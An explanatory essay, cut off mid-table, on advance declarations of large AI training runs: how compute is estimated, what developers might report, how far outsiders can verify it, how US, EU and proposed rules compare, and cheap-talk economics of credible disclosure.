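# Advance declarations of large AI training runs and how far outsiders can trust them

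## What would a company declare before a large training run?

In an advance declaration of a training run, an AI developer states what it intends to train and when, before the run starts. The recipient might be the developer's own government, the other parties to a treaty, or the public. Such declarations are of interest because a small number of very large runs produce the most capable AI models, so anyone who knew of those runs in advance would know a good deal about where the technology was heading.

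### What happens in a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. A large language model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, which are random at the start of the first phase, pretraining. The developer's software feeds in text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

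Pretraining used to take nearly all of the computation. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model in the phase after pretraining, according to one estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

Both phases run on a cluster, which is thousands of specialised chips joined by a fast network into one machine. The Memphis cluster of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to reach 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in July 2024. Large runs usually last two to four months. The research group Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculates that a run longer than about nine months makes poor economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and algorithms.

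Before a large training run, the developer has to secure chips and electricity, settle the model's design, and run smaller experiments to forecast how the full-sized model will turn out. In a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called such experiments essential before a long and costly pretraining run. Developers publish little about their internal processes, but Erben and colleagues infer from the expense that a company has a fairly firm plan in the last weeks before a run. In a declaration, the company would disclose part of that plan.

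### Counting the operations

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with fractional parts. Erben and colleagues give a formula that works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

The peak figure comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and is close to 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

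Take a cluster of 100,000 such chips that runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the sum is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is a very large run by public standards. It would use about thirty times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. In a summary from mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

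The accuracy of this estimate depends on its inputs. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, and that range alone would put the example between 1.6 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The number format also matters, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the chip's peak speed.

A second method ignores the hardware and works from the model. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations, the convention that the US Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote into its proposed reporting rule. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token:

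training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with one trillion active parameters would reach 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP after about 52 trillion tokens. European guidelines accept estimates of either kind, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

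Meta published most of the relevant figures for Llama 3.1 405B, so the methods can be used together on it. Erben and colleagues report that the six-operations formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the model's 405 billion parameters, about 6% below a more detailed count. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to do that much computation, which is a normal length for a run.

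People outside the companies already do this arithmetic using guesses. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's model Mythos, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. Any of those assumptions could be wrong, and a declaration would replace them with the developer's own figures.

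### The items on the list

The fullest proposal for what a developer might share is *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. It builds on a promise that sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their most advanced models "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. Belfield proposes eight items, which the table lists beside an invented declaration for the 90-day run above.

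| Item | What a declaration might contain | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | When evaluators need staff free; how quickly one model follows another |
| Compute | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Whether the run crosses a legal threshold; a rough guide to cost, energy use and capability |
| Training data | 52 trillion tokens of text and code; no biological sequences; filters against planted documents | Whether the model might pick up dangerous biological skills; how well the developer guards against sabotage of the data |
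| Expected capability | Better than the developer's current best model; may approach its own risk threshold for hacking | Which risks to prepare for, and how well the developer can predict its own results |
| Monitoring | Tests at fixed points during the run, with conditions for stopping | Whether the developer would notice a surprise before the end |
| Cluster | One site, 100,000 chips, a named owner, gas turbines | Where the run happens, who answers for it, how much capacity the site has in total |
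| Security | Level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research organisation RAND | How hard theft or sabotage would be, and where a government might help |
| Evaluators | An internal team and one outside body, with six weeks for testing | Whether anyone independent will test the model, and with how much time |

Belfield argues that declaring these items should not burden a company much, since it must already have the information to carry out the run and keep its other promises. That is persuasive for dates, chips and sites, but less so for expected capability, which the company can only forecast. Belfield says that training can bring surprises, which is why he includes the item on monitoring. He also accepts that some items are commercially sensitive or could help an attacker, and would share those only with trusted recipients such as a home government.

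Other lists overlap with Belfield's but focus more on the model's design. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that governments receive information on "current and upcoming training runs", including the architecture, the training techniques and the objectives, such as the reward functions used in reinforcement learning. For notices under the AI Act, Erben and colleagues want the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic dimensions of the model. Belfield's list includes these last figures only to the extent that a cluster's total computing power implies them, but they matter for the use he most wants to make of the list.

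### Why the items constrain one another

Belfield points out that a recipient can check the entries against each other. A run's length, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent because of scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's performance improves as developers add compute and data. Outsiders have some reason to think each entry is accurate if the four are consistent, and the recipient has grounds for further questions if they aren't.

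In the worked example, suppose the developer declares the same cluster and the same 90 days but only 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. Utilisation would then have to be 4%, far below normal. The run may be using only a small part of the cluster while the rest serves customers, the compute figure may be wrong, or a second run may be under way on the same cluster. The recipient can't tell which from the mismatch alone, but can ask the developer about each possibility.

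If the developer instead halves the true figure, implied utilisation comes out at 20%, which is at the bottom of the normal range and so doesn't look odd. The model-based formula offers a second check only if the recipient knows the number of active parameters, which Belfield's list omits and a developer could also misreport. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. The comparison therefore catches gross errors and careless lies. Erben and colleagues concede that it cannot expose a fraud whose numbers are consistent with one another, because the recipient sees only what the developer chose to report.

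Expected capability is the least precise of Belfield's four quantities. Scaling laws forecast a model's average error at predicting text fairly well, but compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, which is what governments worry about. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models have further weakened the link between compute and capability. They also make it less clear which operations to count in the compute total, and because this is disputed, a developer has some room to choose the figure it declares.

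### Three claims in one declaration

A developer that declares a training run is claiming that it intends to carry out the run, that the run will have the stated size, dates, location and purpose, and that it has declared every other run it should have.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, verifies the "correctness" and "completeness" of what states declare. The agency calls a declaration correct if the state has not diverted the material it declared, and complete if the state has no other nuclear material. For AI, a declaration is correct if the declared runs are as described, and complete if the developer left out no run that it should have declared.

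An inspectorate can do well at checking whether declarations are correct and badly at checking whether they are complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). By 2013 the IAEA was telling its member states that it had both the right and the obligation to verify both (IAEA, 2013).

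A company that declares a future training run is claiming that it plans to carry one out. Nuclear declarations have no close counterpart to this claim, because uranium is already in storage when a state declares it. Before the run's start date, outsiders can examine only preparations, such as a finished cluster or a signed contract for chips, and these could serve more than one plan. A company might also announce a run it has no firm intention of carrying out, to impress investors or discourage a competitor.

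Belfield's eight items are nearly all about correctness, because they describe one run in detail. Only the cluster entry bears on completeness, and its help is limited. A 90-day run occupies a cluster for a quarter of the year, and a description of that run doesn't show whether the same chips spend the other nine months serving customers, running experiments, or carrying out three more runs of the same size. Belfield holds that a cluster drawing one gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training, so its purpose would be hard to hide. He offers no calculation for this, and a company with enough customers might well find it economic to use such a cluster to serve them. The cluster entry also can't reveal runs on a cluster that the developer never mentions.

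### What the notice is for

How much each claim matters depends on why the recipient wants to know.

The most modest reason for advance declarations is that they give outsiders time to prepare. Outside evaluators can book staff and build tests if they know when a model will be ready. Governments can also prepare for its release, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives examples ranging from cyber defence and policing to schools and retraining programmes. Even notice given just before a run starts gives them the two to four months that the run lasts. Until recently, governments normally got no such notice. Belfield wrote that they heard of a new leading model when the company announced it, unless the company volunteered the news earlier. He expected few notices, from a handful of companies that could each manage such a run once or twice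 a year. The number of notices may grow faster than that suggests, since Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects around 30 by the start of 2027.

A declaration also leaves a record. If a company names an outside evaluator and promises it six weeks for testing, anyone who reads the published test results can ask whether the evaluator got six weeks. This works only if the declaration was specific, because a promise of "appropriate external testing" gives readers nothing to compare with the results.

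Reassurance is the most demanding purpose of a declaration. A government wants to know that no secret or badly secured run is under way on its territory, and rival states want to know the same about each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could leave the state at a strategic disadvantage. The paper divides the task of verification much as the nuclear inspectors do. A verifier would have to confirm that large clusters are being used as declared. It would also have to account for the use of every known data centre, and establish that nobody has hidden others or scattered a large stock of chips across many small sites. A rival state deciding whether to hold back its own programme most needs to know about any undeclared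 run, whereas an evaluator planning next spring's work can use an accurate notice of one run even if the company has kept another secret.

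## What do existing rules and proposals ask companies to report before training?

None of the laws, bills and proposals described here requires AI developers to declare each year which large training runs they plan to carry out. The closest was a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, which would have required companies to report every quarter what they planned for the next six months. The rule had not been finalized when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The European Union requires notice model by model, and the notice may arrive before a training run or a few weeks into it. American state laws mostly apply once a company releases a model. Several proposals would make the duties begin when training starts.

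### Six months ahead, every quarter

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or planning to develop, very capable AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government question companies in industries that matter to national defence. The department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. After a pilot survey in January 2024, BIS published a draft rule that September. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented the rule as an extension of the bureau's long-running surveys of the defence industry. Officials wanted to know how capable and secure the most advanced models were.

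The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required companies to report two activities if they were under way or planned within six months. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The second was acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. American companies would have had to include their foreign branches, and the rule would also have applied to anyone located in the United States.

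A cluster at the second threshold contains about 100,000 H100 chips if one counts operations on 16-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A company that owned such a cluster could therefore reach the training-run threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so BIS had good reason to ask about the hardware as well as the runs.

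Under the draft, notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to include everything planned for the following six months, so a run planned well ahead would have appeared twice. A company that intended to start a run on 1 September would have reported it in April and again in July, and BIS could have compared the two entries to see whether the plan had changed. The draft has no other procedure for announcing a change of plan.

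The quarterly timetable left a gap for runs planned at short notice. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to do a training run, which starts on 1 June and lasts 90 days. The company has just missed the April deadline, so BIS first hears of the run on 15 July, when training is about half over.

The first notice would also have told BIS rather little. The company had only to identify its activities, and BIS would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The questions had to deal with:

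- current and planned training, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security

The company had 14 days to resubmit an incomplete notice or answer and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. In the example above, if questions had been sent to the company on 15 July, it would have answered them by 14 August, two weeks before training ended.

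Companies would also have had to report inactivity. After a quarter in which it declared an activity, a company with nothing new to report would have had to say so on each of the next seven filing dates. It could then have stopped filing until it had another activity to declare. This part of the draft bears most directly on whether a company's declarations are complete, because an executive who hid a run would have had to sign a false statement rather than just stay silent. The requirement would not have covered a company that hid its first large run, since it applied only after a first notice.

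The draft sets no penalty of its own. Under the Defense Production Act, someone who wilfully ignores such a survey faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a run of this size, but the prison term might deter its executives.

The draft cites the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order on defence resources, and Biden's Executive Order 14110 as its legal authorities. Only the last of these concerned AI, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

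### When does a European provider "know"?

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition, or the day "it becomes known" that it will.

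The lead time therefore depends on when a provider is considered to know that its model will exceed the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, providers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing resources in advance. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a provider should estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider is considered to know, and the two weeks start.

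At a steady pace, the 90-day run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations on its third day. A provider that counted from then could send its notice on day 17. A provider that had fixed its compute budget a month before the start would have to send the notice two weeks before the run. Both dates are possible under the article, and the Commission would need to see internal planning documents to tell whether a provider that filed on day 17 should have filed a month earlier.

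The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A provider may add an argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, so the public learns of them eventually. But each notice covers only one model, so a provider doesn't have to say what it will train next, and it files nothing in a year without a qualifying model.

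The duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of such models a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that is far more than any American penalty described in this section.

### American laws, a bill and an accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, lets a company begin a training run without telling the state anything about it. The act applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on a new model when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the state's emergency office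 a summary of the risks they see in using their models internally. Violations cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian model and also focuses on published frameworks and incident reports.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would bring much of this into federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of 22 July, would require a developer to have a yearly filing in place before it can lawfully develop a model. The filing would list only the company's names, addresses, main owners and three people to contact, with nothing about planned training runs. Congress could turn it into an advance declaration with a short amendment, since the filing, the deadline and the office to receive it would already exist.

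"Large" developers must file the statement. A developer is large if it has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company has at least 90 days to file after it first meets this definition, which can't happen until its first such run has started. A newcomer could therefore complete a 90-day run before its first statement was due. Operating without a statement, or putting false information in one, carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. Most other violations of the reporting duties would cost up to $1 million each, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

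The FRONTIER Act defines what counts towards the threshold more carefully than the Commerce draft does. It adds the compute used in the original run to the compute used in all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. A model that took 0.8 × 10^26 operations of pretraining and 0.5 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning would therefore be covered, because the total is 1.3 × 10^26. Under the Commerce draft, its developer might have argued that these were two runs, both too small to report. The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which would become a weakness if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

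The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through conduct such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The government could therefore stop a run but would have no right to hear of it beforehand. It might still learn of a run through outside verification. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their records, staff and systems. That organisation would report to the government at least every six months and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger. With that much access, it would probably come across the company's training plans, but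 the bill doesn't require its reports to include them.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. None of these measures requires companies to notify the government before a training run. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could both comply and still produce reports that can't be compared.

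| | Commerce draft | EU AI Act, Article 52 | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Run above 10^26 operations or cluster above 10^20 per second, current or planned | Model above 10^25 operations | Model above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Model above 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Company signs |
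| Lead time | Up to six months; none for some runs planned at short notice | Two weeks after the provider knows | None | Yearly statement before development, without run dates | None |
| Frequency | Quarterly | Once per model | Quarterly risk summaries; report at each release | Yearly statement; quarterly risk summaries; report at each release | Not fixed |
| Content on future runs | Planned runs and clusters, then answers to questions | The model concerned | None | None | None |
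| Recipient | BIS | European Commission | State emergency office and public | Commerce Department and public | Board committee |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | $10,000 a day for the statement; up to $1 million per violation elsewhere | None |
| Status | Proposed in 2024; order behind it revoked in January 2025 | Applies since August 2025 | Applies since January 2026 | Bill, text of July 2026 | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

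### Proposals that go beyond notice

Belfield saw the reporting duties of 2024 as a first step toward stricter rules. Companies would begin by notifying the government of planned frontier runs. As models became more dangerous, developers would have to submit a risk assessment making a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, like the "safety cases" that operators of nuclear power plants already submit. The developer would describe the capabilities it expects, its security and its testing plans, and outside assessors would respond. In the last stage, a regulator would have to approve the run before it started, as regulators now do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

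He would enforce this through access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run, and any run not reported to the government would have to stop. Losing access to chips might deter a company more than a fine would, because a developer cannot do business without them. The government would also have to control who buys chips, which is much more work than collecting notices.

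Belfield expects little extra burden at any stage. That is plausible for a notice, and probably for a written assessment that the company can prepare while it gets ready to train. Approval would be a greater burden because the company must wait for someone else's decision. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for four weeks would cost about $134 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer could reduce that loss by using the chips to serve customers while it waits, but its rivals would still gain four weeks.

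In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under international monitoring. This would ban every run that the American and European thresholds cover, and declarations would be used to show that smaller runs were within the limits. The researchers acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

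In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked for some of what Belfield had described. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an "early outline" of federal legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Amodei published it alongside news that Anthropic had postponed its own next training run.

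The first principle, the most relevant to advance declarations, would require companies to assess a new frontier model's safety, alignment and security risks before training it or using it internally, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that developers would share key sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. A regulator that received a risk assessment before training would also learn that a run was coming, so the assessment would in effect be an advance declaration. Neither account mentions a minimum interval between the assessment and the run, and without one a company could submit its assessment the evening before training started.

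Amodei also wants the law to slow development by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A decision to block training has to rest on a forecast, so expected capability would become the most consequential item in a declaration, even though it is the least precise. Anthropic had earlier sent Congress a narrower proposal. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (October 2026) reported that the confidential draft would let the government block models only above the harm threshold in the FRONTIER Act, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

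Another of Amodei's principles is that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. The principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A regulator that knew when a model had finished training would also know when that model could first lawfully help develop its successor, though the rule would not require companies to announce training runs. In most areas, the federal law would add to state rules rather than replace them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", at a time when states still led AI regulation.

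OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. The plan, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. The plan builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much their monitoring of models must improve before they cross each threshold, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

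The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). It is calculated from the average prediction error, which scaling laws forecast, so before a run a company could declare with some confidence what perplexity it expected and whether the model would cross a limit. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki conceded that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare across companies. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much stronger through reinforcement learning.

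OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Advance declarations could help with this problem. But the plan gives governments no specific role, and Diario TI notes that it leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that ignored it. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot verify, so publishing them would not reassure a rival that doubted them.

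### What opponents object to

David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 he described its lobbying as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that endangered AI start-ups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would have to wait in line for testing and that China would win as a result.

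Sacks's point about queues has some merit. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, a slow regulator could change which company is ahead. But Sacks's argument is about rules that require approval, and under the Commerce draft, a company that had sent its notice could start its run without waiting for an answer.

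The claim about start-ups is weaker when applied to notices. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at the same assumed price of $2 an hour. For a company spending that much, emailing a notice every three months would be a small burden. The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would also exempt nearly all start-ups from its heavier duties.

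A stronger version of the charge concerns who writes the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accepts that such rules apply only to the largest developers and objects for that reason. Freedom Bunker reports him as saying that companies with many lawyers would shape the rules and then shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Incumbents have little to shape in a simple notice but much more in a risk assessment, because somebody must decide what a satisfactory assessment looks like, and the companies that already produce them will have the most say.

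Hot Air claims that the auditors and evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from organisations tied to Anthropic by money, marriage or a shared movement. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to hire a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. For licensed verification organisations, it leaves the details of conflicts of interest to later regulations, so the concern about personal ties would remain until those regulations were written.

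Others suspect the companies' motives and conclude that governments should do more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. His argument counts against the White House accord and OpenAI's plan for agreement among developers, but not against a compulsory notice to a public body.

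Companies might also report dishonestly. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants mandatory risk assessments but can't see how to specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping another as its main policy. Such frameworks are long and rely on judgement, so a company can comply with the law while saying little. It has less room to do so when reporting a start date or a number of operations, although it can still make a mistake or lie.

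On China, Amodei replies that the United States can hold back its rival in other ways, such as tighter controls on chip exports, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. His answer depends on the size of that lead, which he puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. Filing a notice would not shorten it, but an approval process lasting several months could use up most of it. Opponents of approval still have a reason to resist even a notice requirement, because Belfield presents it as the first step toward requiring a regulator's permission.

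## When should anyone believe a statement about future plans?

A company that declares its training plans usually wants something from its readers. It may overstate its next run so that investors put in more money or a rival gives up. It may understate the run to stay below a reporting threshold, or to keep competitors from noticing that it is ahead. It might even want to tell investors about an enormous run and a regulator about a modest one. Readers know this, so they discount what the company tells them.

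Economists have worked out that how much a reader can believe a statement about future plans depends on how far the developer's interests differ from the reader's, whether the reader can check any of the statement, and what the developer would lose by lying.

### When talk costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and can send any message without penalty. The receiver can't check the message, and then makes a decision that affects them both.

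Suppose a government agency must decide how much electricity and how many evaluators to set aside for a company's next training run. Call the size of the run t, on a scale where 0 means no run and 1 means a run of 10^27 FLOP. The agency thinks every size in between is equally likely. It chooses a level of preparation, y, and wants y to match t. The company would like a little more help than that, so it wants y to equal t + b, where b is its bias. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through this version of the model, in which each side's loss is the squared distance from the decision it prefers:

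agency's loss = (y − t)²

company's loss = (y − t − b)²

With a bias of 0.1, the company wants the agency to prepare for a run 10^26 FLOP larger than the one it plans. If the agency believed any number it heard, a company planning a run of 0.5 would claim 0.6. The agency can work this out, so it won't simply believe an exact number.

It can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the company reveals only whether its run is below or above a cut-off, c. If the agency hears "below", it prepares for the average run in that range, c/2. If it hears "above", it prepares for (1 + c)/2. A company whose run is exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise companies just to one side of it would lie. The decision it prefers, c + b, must therefore be halfway between the agency's two responses:

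c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The agency prepares for a run of 0.15 if the company says its run is below the cut-off, and for 0.65 if the company says it is above. A company at the cut-off wants the agency to prepare for 0.4, which is halfway between the two. A company planning a run of 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. It therefore admits that its run is below the cut-off, because exaggerating would bring far more preparation than it wants.

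At a bias of 0.25, the formula puts the cut-off at zero, so there is no "below" range and the agency learns nothing. With a smaller bias, the company can credibly report more than two ranges, as long as each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. The table shows the most the company can convey. The last column gives the agency's average squared error as a share of its error with no message.

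| Bias | Cut-offs the company can credibly report | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | None | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.02 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64 | 8% |

These are best cases, because at any bias the company and the agency can also settle into a pattern where the company says the same thing whatever it plans and the agency ignores the statement. Neither could do better by changing its behaviour alone, so the pattern can last.

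The result is reversed for a company that wants to look smaller than it is. A bias of 0.1 in that direction moves the cut-off to 0.7. The company's admission that its run is above 0.7 is then more precise than a claim that it is below, because the admission narrows the size to a range of 0.3.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, messages in this kind of game always sort the facts into ranges like these. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

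The theory gives some support to asking companies a yes-or-no question instead of asking for a number that nobody can check. Kawamura, who studied how authorities consult interested parties, found that yes-or-no messages hold up well when the main problem is exaggeration. But whether companies answer truthfully also depends on where the legislator puts the cut-off. On the scale above, the American threshold of 10^26 operations is at 0.1. If the agency took answers at face value, it would prepare for 0.05 when a company answered "below" and for 0.55 when it answered "above". A company planning a run of 0.15 wants the agency to prepare for 0.25, which is closer to 0.05 than to 0.55, so it would falsely answer "below" even though it generally wants more preparation.

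The model assumes that the agency knows the company's bias. A real regulator may not even know its direction, because a company that wants more electricity may also want fewer inspections. The model also has only one sender and one fact. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites work by the economist Marco Battaglini showing that several senders can reveal everything when there is more than one issue. An agency might therefore learn more by asking the chip supplier and the electricity company as well as the developer. Having its own evidence does not always help the agency, because a receiver with some private information may get a less informative message from the sender, as *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows.

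The size of the run is also fixed in the model, but a real company can honestly declare its plan in January and change it in March.

### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Companies often announce their plans to everyone at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied how the presence of one audience changes what another can believe. In their model, the sender knows which of two situations is true, and each audience chooses between two actions. A claim is credible only if, in both situations, the sender would do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying.

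Suppose a company is planning either a large run or a small one. The table gives invented figures for what the company gains by telling the truth instead of lying.

| Actual plan | Truth to investors | Truth to the regulator | Truth to both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large run | +$300 million | −$100 million | +$200 million |
| Small run | −$50 million | +$100 million | +$50 million |

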